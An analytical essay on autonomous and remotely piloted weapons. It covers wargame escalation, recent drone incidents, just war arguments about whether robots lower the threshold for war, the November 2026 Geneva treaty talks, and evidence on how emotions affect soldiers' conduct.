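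China turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died yet, but the two allies decided they had put up with enough and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China responded with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. By the end of the game, the Americans were considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

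The Chinese players may have thought that destroying unmanned ships and aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure, and it was until their opponents had lost too many. Lin-Greenberg described this limit, which a wargame about a single lost drone could not reveal.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as was mostly the case for Japan and the United States. RAND found it most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as was mostly the case for China. The safer arrangement put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage, because they spent much of the game reacting to Chinese moves. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones. This fits Fearon's point that a threat is more convincing when the side making it gives up or risks something.

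RAND's summary says that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. But in the published sequence of moves, confusion and impatience seem to have contributed more to the escalation than speed did. The side that relied mainly on human decisions deliberately launched the first deadly attack. A single game with imagined technology can show how such a war could happen, but not how likely it is.

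### How two automated defences could set each other off

Speed matters more if both sides allow their machines to return fire. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with drones and ships that may shoot back automatically:

1. The software on one side's drone mistakes the sun's reflection for a missile launch and fires at the ship it seems to have come from.
2. The ship's defences detect a real missile. They destroy it and fire at the drone and at the vessel controlling it.
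3. That vessel's defences detect a real attack and fire back at the ship.

Only the first step involves an error. After that, both systems work as designed, and each has good evidence that the other is attacking.

Suppose that every shot has a probability r of triggering a shot from the other side. One false alarm then leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) shots, including the first. The average is two shots if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the firing continues until someone intervenes or one side can no longer shoot. Navies want r to be high because a defence needs to respond reliably. If each reply takes two seconds and a commander needs a minute to understand what is happening and stop it, there could be 30 replies before the order to cease fire.

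The danger depends on what the machines are allowed to attack. A ship that automatically destroys incoming missiles gives the other side nothing to avenge. A chain of automatic retaliation requires a system that also attacks whoever fired, and a rule that a person must approve such attacks would break the chain. Horowitz and colleagues add that fast automated reactions might be useful when only one side has them, because they can strengthen deterrence and give leaders more time, but might be harmful when both sides have them.

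Analysts sometimes call the feared result a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. No flash war has happened, and Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war of any kind, although accidents have often raised tensions between states. The behavior of more capable software is also hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate.

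### When it pays to strike first

Machines can also lead their commanders to act sooner. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described a "premium on haste", the advantage a state gains by attacking before its enemy does. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that his idea may apply to automated forces.

Suppose a leader rates the harm from striking first at 40, from being struck first at 100, and from peace at zero. The leader does better by striking if the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. Now suppose both sides build swarms of drones that could destroy the other's swarm on the ground. If this raises the harm from being struck first to 200, striking is better whenever the chance of attack is above 20%. The enemy can do the same calculation, and knowing that its rival is now quicker to attack gives it another reason to strike first. This reasoning could lead two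 states to war even though both would prefer peace.

Horowitz and colleagues are most worried about nuclear powers. A government that fears losing a conventional war at machine speed might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch nuclear weapons, or use them first.

But automation could also reduce the pressure to act quickly. Software that interprets satellite and drone images could add to the reassurance leaders already get from watching a border, and more robust communications would make them less afraid of losing control of their forces. Dan Reiter argued in a 1995 article, which Horowitz and colleagues cite, that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". Leaders apparently resist the temptation to strike first most of the time, but it is harder to know whether they would still resist it with only minutes to decide.

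### Drones over countries that are not at war

During the war in Ukraine, governments have had to react to drones crossing their borders. At least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in a single night in November 2026 during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). These were Ukrainian military drones over friendly countries, so nobody had reason to treat them as an attack.

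Russian aircraft are harder to interpret. On 20 November, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. The Polish prime minister called this a likely provocation, timed to coincide with European military exercises in the country (PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). A few days later, Poland's military authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they held their fire when it turned east (Vivdych, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, 2026). On 27 November, Latvia sent an interceptor drone after an aircraft that had briefly crossed its eastern border, but did not identify the aircraft's origin (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

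A state would have been much less likely to send a series of crewed aircraft over these borders by mistake, or to be able to deny sending them. A drone that has lost its way because of jamming can look the same from the ground as one sent to test the defences. This ambiguity helps a government that wants to avoid a confrontation, because it can accept an innocent explanation. It also helps a government that wants to probe its neighbours without facing consequences.

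The same problem is likely to grow at sea. The Atlantic Council describes long-range autonomous underwater vehicles as cheap, expendable and harder to trace to their owners than crewed submersibles. A state whose undersea cable is cut may not know whom to blame, or may blame the wrong country.

### Deaths, intent and time

Whether an incident escalates depends heavily on whether anyone dies. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed restraint because the aircraft they lost had no crew, a reason that does not apply when a drone hits a barracks or a block of flats. But deaths do not always lead to war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) points out that an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran. The war two years later began with a deliberate American attack.

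Leaders also respond to what they think the other side meant. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. President John F. Kennedy did not retaliate, although he said the United States should bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes. He had time to keep negotiating while he waited to see if there would be a second attack, and none came.

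Time may therefore matter more than either deaths or intent, because leaders need time to find out who died and what the other side intended. Trump had about a day in 2019, and the Polish forces had long enough to see a drone turn round. Remotely piloted drones don't reduce that time, so they probably make each incident less dangerous, even if there are more incidents. An autonomous weapon that is allowed to return fire removes that time. It is most dangerous close to an enemy's crewed ships and aircraft, where its first mistake could kill people and the enemy's machines could fire back before anyone had explained the mistake.

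Governments can reduce this danger with rules, but the existing ones were written for vehicles with crews. A Russian fighter once dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. According to CNAS (2024), this would have broken an agreement between the two countries on avoiding dangerous encounters if the drone had carried a pilot. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that experts in a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own unmanned craft even if China refuses to. If one side's machines behaved predictably, the other side could at least tell more easily when they had made a mistake.

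## Whether easier wars are a moral objection to the weapons

Even if robots make wars easier to start, that alone does not make it wrong for states to build them. Railways and aircraft carriers also made wars easier to fight, and hardly anyone considers them immoral for that reason.

Philosophers have turned to just war theory, the tradition behind much of the law of war, to try to explain why making wars easier to start would be a moral objection to the weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* (Roff, 2015) lists six conditions a state must meet before it may go to war: a just cause, the right intention, a proper authority, a reasonable chance of success, last resort and proportionality. The objection to robots usually rests on either last resort or proportionality.

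### Proportionality

A war is proportionate if it does at least as much good as harm. Roff follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who counts only the goods that belong to the just cause, such as repelling an invasion, but counts every foreseeable harm, whoever suffers it. Damage to the world economy therefore counts against a war, although a boost to the world economy would not count in its favour.

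Leaders often count only the harm to their own country. Suppose a war would achieve 50 units of good but do 60 units of harm to the leader's own country and 70 to foreigners. A leader who ignores foreigners will stay at peace, because 60 is more than 50. If robots reduce the harm to the leader's country to 10, the same leader will fight. Counting everyone, the war would do 80 units more harm than good without robots and 30 more with them. It is wrong either way, but without robots the leader's fear of losing soldiers would prevent it.

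If foreigners would lose only 30 units, the war would do 40 units more harm than good without robots, but 10 units more good than harm with them. So robots can make a disproportionate war proportionate, and not every additional war would be unjust.

Roff's own argument is more ambitious. She takes the case most favourable to the weapons, in which an aggressor threatens a state's territory or independence and the defender considers sending only autonomous weapons. The defender would lose nothing but machines. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

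1. A war is wrong if its foreseeable harms outweigh the good of its just cause.
2. Those harms include the effects on later rounds of the conflict and on other states.
3. Fighting with autonomous weapons makes peace harder to negotiate and starts an arms race, which makes further wars more likely.
4. These harms outweigh even the good of self-defence.
5. A state may therefore not fight even a defensive war with autonomous weapons.

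Later rounds matter because the robots might fail. The defender would then have to surrender or send soldiers, so it cannot justify the war as if the first round were certain to be the last. Roff writes the test as a sum over every stage of the conflict, where b is the relevant good at each stage and h is the harm:

**P = (b₀ − h₀) + (b₁ − h₁) + … + (bₙ − hₙ)**

The war is proportionate if P is zero or more. The good and harm at each stage depend on what the state did earlier, including which weapons it used.

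An example with invented numbers shows what her conclusion requires.

| | Robots only | Human soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Good of repelling the attack | +100 | +100 |
| Harm to the aggressor's people | −40 | −40 |
| Deaths of the defender's soldiers | 0 | −30 |
| Later harm from hatred and an arms race | −80 | −20 |
| Total | −20 | +10 |

Robots look better until we count the later harm from using them, in the fourth row, which makes the robot war disproportionate. If that harm were 45 instead of 80, the robot war would be proportionate and better than the war fought by soldiers. The comparison depends on the size of that harm, which Roff, who calls her arguments conjectural, does not estimate.

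Her evidence that robots provoke hatred comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which she says helped terrorist groups to recruit. She expects autonomous weapons to cause more resentment, because an enemy will take their use to mean that its people are not worth sending a human to fight. But people whose neighbours die in a missile strike have reason to hate whoever fired it, even if the missile came from a crewed jet, so the evidence from drones does not show how much of the anger was about the weapon rather than the killing.

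Roff also cites research showing that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, whereas about two thirds of civil wars ended in one side's surrender or destruction. She expects the hatred caused by robots to make wars between states more like civil wars. But civil wars are also hard to settle because both sides usually want to govern the same country.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that any military advantage causes resentment, including larger numbers or a better position on the battlefield. In most modern wars, a government fights a much weaker armed group, so autonomous weapons might add little to the anger already there. This is a reasonable doubt about Roff's estimate. Phillips adds, less convincingly, that a state with a just cause need not care much what its enemy thinks. Roff is concerned with whether the war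 can end, and an enemy in the wrong can still refuse to stop fighting.

Roff accepts that her conclusion is counterintuitive, since a state may have to risk its soldiers' lives when it could send machines. Critics would call this morally perverse. She answers that they are considering only the immediate effects, and that risking soldiers at the start may save more people later. That answer works if the later harm is as large as she fears, but if it is smaller, soldiers would die only to make their government more hesitant to go to war.

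### Last resort

The other form of the objection draws on Asaro's and Sharkey's claim that governments hesitate to fight because they fear losing their own soldiers:

1. A state may go to war only after trying the reasonable alternatives.
2. Leaders try those alternatives partly because a war would kill their own soldiers and cost them public support.
3. Robots reduce both costs.
4. Leaders with robots will therefore go to war more often without trying the alternatives.
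5. It is wrong to build weapons that predictably lead to unjust wars, unless they do enough good to make up for it.

Neither Asaro nor Sharkey sets out the argument in this form, and the last premise usually goes unstated. Without that premise, the argument shows only that leaders will behave badly. The argument also applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous weapons.

### Blanchard and Taddeo's reply

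Blanchard and Taddeo, whose research the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, reject both forms of the objection, arguing that jus ad bellum is the wrong framework for judging autonomous weapons. They accept that the wars critics fear may happen, and they do not defend the weapons.

Blanchard and Taddeo first point out that proportionality is hard to calculate. Even for a single war, a government must predict deaths and damage that nobody can foresee, and compare very different kinds of harm. If autonomous weapons save lives but killing by algorithm violates human dignity, there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Adding up the effects of a series of future wars is harder still. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke claimed that ruthless methods are kind because they end wars quickly. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied that this depends on whether the enemy becomes equally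 ruthless, so no general rule can establish whether the wars would be shorter. Blanchard and Taddeo think that predictions about how robots would affect the number of future wars face the same problem.

This is a serious problem for Roff, because to show that even self-defence is disproportionate, she must show that the total harm outweighs a very large good. One can defend the more modest claim that robots will increase the number of unjust wars without estimating that total. Similarly, a road safety agency can know that drunk driving causes more crashes without being able to predict how a particular driver's evening will end. Uncertainty also counts equally against anyone who claims that robots will make war less destructive overall.

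Blanchard and Taddeo also distinguish proportionality from precision. Precision is a property of the weapon that engineers can measure, for example by the size of a blast, while proportionality depends on what a war is for and what it does to everyone involved. An army could hit every target exactly and still fight a disproportionate war if its cause were trivial. Blanchard and Taddeo are right, and the distinction undermines the common claim that accurate weapons make wars proportionate. It weakens Roff's argument much less, because that argument concerns hatred and arms races and would apply even to a perfectly accurate robot.

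Their third point is that technology changes what war is. People have traditionally thought of war as a contest in which both sides face danger. Some philosophers argue that killing by drone, with no danger to the attacker, is a different kind of violence and needs its own rules. Blanchard and Taddeo therefore want to know what kind of conflict states would be starting with robots before asking whether robots will cause a rush to war.

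New rules may well be necessary, but the attacks kill people whatever philosophers call the violence. Redefining war too readily is also dangerous, as the American argument that the boat strikes were not "hostilities" shows.

They reply that a leader who goes to war without properly trying the alternatives violates the principle of last resort, so the war is unjust whatever weapons the army uses. Robots may tempt leaders to break this principle, but the leaders are responsible for breaking it, and how often they do so is an empirical question about politicians.

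That is correct about who breaks the rule, but it does not settle whether anyone should build the weapon. If a bank leaves its vault open, the thief is still guilty of theft, but the bank had good reason to lock it. While the leader is wrong under the principle of last resort, the case against the weapon needs a separate principle, that people should not make serious wrongdoing easier without a good enough reason. Blanchard and Taddeo do not argue against that principle.

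They also concede that weapons can influence whether a leader thinks any alternative to war is still worth trying. Their example is Kosovo, where NATO bombed from high altitude in 1999 to protect its pilots. Walzer objected that this shifted too much of the danger onto civilians, and another critic argued that NATO had not gone to war as a last resort.

### Counting the consequences directly

The worry that military robots would make wars easier to start does not have to depend on just war theory. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay about autonomous weapons, bases the argument on expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The essay argues that autonomous weapons make armed conflicts more likely to start or escalate, possibly into a global or nuclear war, and that this added risk far outweighs the lives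 saved by replacing soldiers.

A small increase in the number of wars might cancel the benefit of saving soldiers' lives. As a rough calculation, suppose a tenth of the people who die in a country's wars are its own soldiers. If robots saved all of them, deaths per war would fall by 10%, but fighting 11% more wars of the same kind would bring total deaths back to the original level. If its soldiers made up half of the dead, the country would have to fight twice as many wars to reach that level. The objection is therefore strongest for powerful states that fight much weaker enemies, because their own soldiers are a small share of the dead.

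The possibility of a catastrophe matters even more. An additional one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. But nobody knows whether the additional chance is one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. Remotely piloted drones may reduce it, since states have often responded calmly when they lost a machine. The argument from expected deaths is strongest against autonomous weapons that may return fire without a person's approval, and much weaker against armed robots in general.

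### Gunpowder and body armour

Arkin answered Asaro briefly in an early report on his army project, quoted in lemonodor's *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008). He accepted that one could object that robots lower the threshold for war, but he set the issue aside because he considered this typical of "any significant technological advance in weapons and tactics".

Arkin's later papers add little. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he lists the lower threshold for war among the objections to military robots and remarks that some of these objections are not unique to robots, without saying which. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* deals mainly with how soldiers behave once a war has begun. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says the objection has good answers and refers readers to his other writings.

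Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, develops the reply more fully, using the philosopher Bradley Strawser's argument about drones. Gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons each gave some states a large temporary advantage, which could have led to unnecessary wars. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason should also reject every other new military technology, including defensive technology. Dombrovszki makes an exception for technology developed for medical purposes, but this is hard to justify, because better battlefield surgery also means fewer soldiers die, which by the same reasoning would make wars easier to start.

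Body armour, which Arkin does not mention, is a good test of the argument. Armour saves soldiers' lives and so makes war less harmful to the side that wears it. If that were enough to make a technology wrong, an army would have to send its soldiers out unprotected. That is absurd, so the simplest version of the objection fails.

The objection survives if it weighs a technology's benefits against its harms. Armour saves some of the soldiers a government sends into danger, but the government still has to send them and expect some to die. A robot can replace the soldier entirely. Armour may therefore save many lives while hardly affecting the decision to fight, whereas robots may affect it a great deal. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) warns more generally that AI, human enhancement and cyber weapons can all make the use of force more likely even as they reduce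 the risk to individuals. This shared danger is a reason to examine each technology, and it does not make any of them safe.

The reply is stronger for drones that replace jets than it would be for robots that replace infantry, because Walsh and Schulzke's experiments suggested that crewed aircraft had already removed much of the restraint on starting wars before drones arrived.

Arkin also suggested two ways robots might make war less likely. A state without robots might prefer to negotiate with a state that has them, and gruesome video from robots at the front might turn the public against war. The first is plausible, but the resulting peace may consist of weak states giving in to threats. The second depends on the public seeing the video, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep the worst of it secret.

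Phillips also argues that extensive oversight would limit abuse, because he expects the states able to develop autonomous weapons to be large, stable democracies. He adds that the principle of last resort would still forbid these states to fight when diplomacy could work. But the critics doubt that leaders will obey that principle. Dozens of states already have armed drones, many of them not democracies, and the American record shows that oversight can weaken when no soldiers are in danger.

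### Wars that are fought too seldom

A higher threshold for war is sometimes a bad thing. In 1994, months after American soldiers had died in Somalia, the United States and other powers refused to send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after ten of them were murdered. Hundreds of thousands of people died. Some governments might have acted if they could have sent robots.

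This reply is stronger than it may seem, because public support for rescues is especially sensitive to casualties. A country under attack will accept heavy losses to defend itself, but voters are less willing to let their soldiers die for strangers, even when the cause is just. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents were considerably more willing to support using drones than ground troops to stop a massacre in Yemen.

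However, they were also more willing to use drones to protect oil tankers. Fear of casualties holds governments back from any war their country does not need to fight, including rescues but also punitive raids and attempts to overthrow foreign governments. Robots would make all of these easier. Leaders can also describe an ordinary war as a rescue, and robots would give them more opportunity to do so.

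It is also unclear how well robots could carry out a rescue. Much of the killing in Rwanda took place at roadblocks, in churches and in people's homes, often with machetes. Stopping it would have required forces that could stay in a village, tell killers from victims and protect people who had fled. Drones can destroy a convoy or an artillery battery, but they are poorly suited to that work. Kosovo shows a related danger. A government that intervenes only because its own forces will be safe may then fight in ways that put the people it came to help at greater risk.

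The reply does show that whether a lower threshold for war is bad depends on which wars it adds. If most were successful rescues, robots would do good by making them easier to start. The history of armed drones gives little reason to expect that, because states have used them mainly against their own enemies.

### Would robot armies bring peace?

Arandjelović argues in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that autonomous weapons could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. He criticises both sides of the debate for assuming that killer robots would kill people.

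In the first case, both states are powerful. Much of the research behind autonomous weapons is public, and spies will steal a good deal of the rest, so no major power will be the only one to have them for long. If two such states fought, neither would have any reason to risk its people, and the war would involve only machines. Arandjelović thinks a battle between two robot armies would achieve little, if anything.

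In the second case, only one state has robots. The weaker state would be foolish to fight, because both sides would know it would lose. If it surrendered, it might be occupied, which Arandjelović calls undesirable. But it would have lost the war anyway, and surrendering would save the people who would have died fighting. He adds that the stronger state might not invade at all, for fear of damaging its reputation.

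His first case faces a dilemma. If a battle between machines can decide who gets a piece of territory, it achieves a great deal, and states can fight for what they want without risking their soldiers' lives. If it can't decide anything, the losing side still has soldiers and the winning side still has to force it to give in, so either may turn to human targets. Roff's argument about later rounds applies here too, because Arandjelović considers only the first. In RAND's wargame, the players moved on from unmanned targets to a crewed submarine, and drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine.

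The claim that weak states would not resist is also doubtful. It holds only if both sides agree on who would win, and the private information Fearon described often prevents that. Weaker sides also fight when they know the odds are poor. The Vietnamese communists and the Taliban both fought a far stronger United States and outlasted it. People who cannot defeat a robot army in the field can still attack its supply lines, the officials who run the occupation or civilians in the country that sent it.

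Even a surrender without a shot may not save lives. An occupier can imprison, starve or murder the conquered people, and, as Asaro warned, robots would let it do so with fewer human accomplices. The prospect of resistance can also prevent a war, because a state that expects heavy losses may decide not to invade. If weak states always gave in, there would be fewer battles, but strong states would have much more reason to threaten their neighbours. The fear of a bad reputation would be a weak defence, since it has not prevented invasions in the past, when invaders suffered far heavier losses.

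Arandjelović's argument is most plausible when two equally strong states can both see that a war between their machines would end in stalemate. They might then settle, as long as neither hoped to gain an advantage by striking first.

### The United Nations and the Geneva talks

Diplomats have taken up the worry that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, but they have not settled the philosophical question. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. Member states expressed concern about the weapons' effects on global security and on regional and international stability, including the risks of an arms race, of "lowering the threshold for conflict", and of the weapons spreading to armed groups. This concern is about consequences, so Blanchard and Taddeo's criticisms of jus ad bellum arguments barely affect it. But it appears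 in the preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

The Geneva talks were meant to produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the November 2026 review conference, more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

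The attempt failed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. The Guardian report attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Jurist names the United States as well. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome as a minimal agreement. The states that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines and cluster bombs, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

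A treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce the danger of machines firing at each other before anyone can intervene. It would do less to restrain governments that go to war because their own soldiers are safe, since those governments could still use remotely piloted drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposal to require a meaningful human presence on the battlefield addresses that problem more directly, but it has the same difficulty as Roff's conclusion, because it would put soldiers in danger partly to restrain their leaders. A legislature could restrain leaders without endangering soldiers by requiring its approval for any sustained use of force, whether or not the enemy can shoot back.

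## Whether emotions restrain soldiers or drive them to crimes

Whether emotions would help a robot make better choices about whom to attack depends partly on how they affect the soldiers it would replace. Fear and anger may lead soldiers to kill civilians. Compassion may restrain them, and guilt may stop those who have killed civilians from doing so again.

### Arkin's case against human soldiers

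In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots could behave better than people in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. Three of his six reasons concern what stress does to soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while unsure whether someone is a fighter. It has no anger or frustration to cloud its judgment. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress accept only the information that fits what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report crimes by the soldiers fighting beside them.

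His main evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in August and September 2006, the first in its series to ask about ethics. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. According to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, this meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. Arkin quotes these further results:

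| Answer (%) | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47 | 38 |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45 | 60 |
| Would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43 | 30 |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28 | 31 |

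Of the troops surveyed, 17% also agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, replied that anger was normal in people who had seen their friends killed, and that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone.

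Angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to behave unethically, and those who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. A machine without fear, anger or a desire for revenge would lack some of soldiers' main reasons for breaking those laws.

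### How much of the misconduct comes from emotion

The survey measured theft, property damage and hitting people, but not murder, so it provides little evidence of how often soldiers commit the worst crimes. It also relied on soldiers to report their own behaviour, and the published figures differ. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 44% of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person, while Arkin's figures imply 55%. The two calculations may have treated unanswered questions differently, but on either figure many soldiers did not say they would report a killing.

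Anger may also partly reflect exposure to combat, since soldiers who see more fighting have more reasons to be angry and often have more contact with civilians. Warner and colleagues found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in another group of soldiers, studied in Iraq in 2008. Each additional point on their 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds that a soldier had mistreated civilians or their property by about 7%, so ten additional points would roughly double them. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) made no clear difference after they accounted for combat. They did not test anger, but Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, found that aggression was more strongly linked to unethical conduct than fighting, witnessing atrocities or PTSD were. This supports Arkin, although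 the measures of aggression and unethical conduct may overlap, since kicking a civilian is itself aggressive.

Arkin's pessimism about training looks less justified. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one American division gave their troops a course of 60 to 90 minutes in which they discussed war crimes, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the course with 421 from the same brigade about three months after.

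| Answer (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1 | 3.3 (could be chance) |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6 | 64.4 |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8 | 27.3 |

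The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the second group had seen more combat, which should have made its behaviour worse. If a short course can improve soldiers' conduct this much, a robot should have to outperform well-trained soldiers rather than those who answered the survey in 2006.

Many causes of war crimes would remain if robots did the fighting. Arkin's list includes revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. He also notes that armies sometimes kill civilians because it serves their strategy. A commander could still choose a robot's targets for that reason, even if, as Arkin argues, such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence.

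Other deaths are mistakes. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) cites research that found close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets. Better sensors and more time to look might prevent some of these deaths. A remotely piloted drone can provide both, and its operator is in no physical danger, so it offers part of the advantage Arkin expects from fearless machines without being an autonomous weapon.

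### Compassion as a check on killing

Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in 2012 that compassion is an important check on killing civilians. It took the same view in a 2025 report, quoted by Common Dreams, which describes autonomous weapons as lacking "emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence".

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also argues that emotions help people understand one another. A police officer can often read a stranger's intentions because both are human, whereas a machine may mistake fear for a threat. The report acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate human rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but says that people can also respect those rights and face the consequences when they do not. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political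 rights, has similarly said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" should not be developed unless their use can be shown to respect the right to life.

Compassion saves some people. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and had the survivors flown to safety. But most of the soldiers on the ground had the same capacity for compassion, and it did not stop them.

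It is harder to say how often compassion prevents a killing, because nobody records the shots that soldiers decide not to fire. Arkin cites a claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a battle, although 80% had the chance. Some of those who had the chance but did not fire may have been reluctant to kill, and others may have been afraid. Historians have also seriously questioned whether the interviews support the figure.

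Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, tested a small part of the idea on American students. The students tried out a machine that supposedly crushed ladybirds but actually killed nothing. Some sat two feet from it, and others operated it from another room over a video link. Each had to kill at least two insects and could kill up to ten.

Among the 205 students who believed the story, those in the other room reported less negative feeling, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale against 5.9 for those beside the machine. They also killed slightly more insects beyond the required two (5.0 against 4.4), but that difference could be due to chance. In both rooms, students who felt worse tended to kill fewer. This fits the idea that discomfort restrains killing, but Katz and colleagues asked about feelings only afterwards, when students who had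 killed many insects may have persuaded themselves that they did not mind. Katz and colleagues also warn that killing insects in a laboratory is different from killing people in a war.

### Crimes that people commit calmly

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear cause atrocities, but think Arkin leaves out the crimes that people commit calmly, as parts of a system. In the Second Boer War, the British army hunted guerrillas in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara wanted to run the war on statistics, chiefly the number of enemy dead. Counting bodies rewarded units for killing and encouraged them to treat anyone in peasant clothing as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but state that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

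They use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people lose their usual inhibitions against violence, and apply each part of it to autonomous weapons:

- **Authorisation:** People stop judging for themselves when an authority approves of the violence. Operators may defer in the same way to software they do not fully understand, especially if they have only seconds to object.
- **Routinisation:** When an organisation divides killing into small technical tasks, fewer people have occasion to ask whether it is right. Programming a weapon, setting its limits and launching it may be separate jobs.
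- **Dehumanisation:** People find it easier to kill someone they see as a member of a category. An autonomous weapon selects a person because sensor data match a pattern. The people who run it may also come to feel that they are not really making a choice.

This history shows that calm soldiers can commit terrible crimes. It is weaker evidence that emotions would have prevented those crimes, because the soldiers in Vietnam had ordinary human feelings and the demand for high body counts still affected how they fought. Anger and body-count quotas may well have reinforced each other.

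Arkin could reply that a robot built to refuse illegal attacks would ignore a quota. But the value of a robot without emotions still depends heavily on the people who write and approve its rules, because they decide who counts as an enemy. If their definition is as loose as it was in Vietnam, the robot would shoot every farmer who fitted it, while a soldier might still spare one who was terrified. A robot that consistently followed a strict definition would spare farmers whom an angry soldier might have shot.

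### Guilt among soldiers and drone crews

Claude Eatherly, an American pilot, had only a minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, but he felt immense guilt and later became a psychiatric patient. Psychologists now use the term "moral injury" for lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. It can include guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and a loss of purpose.

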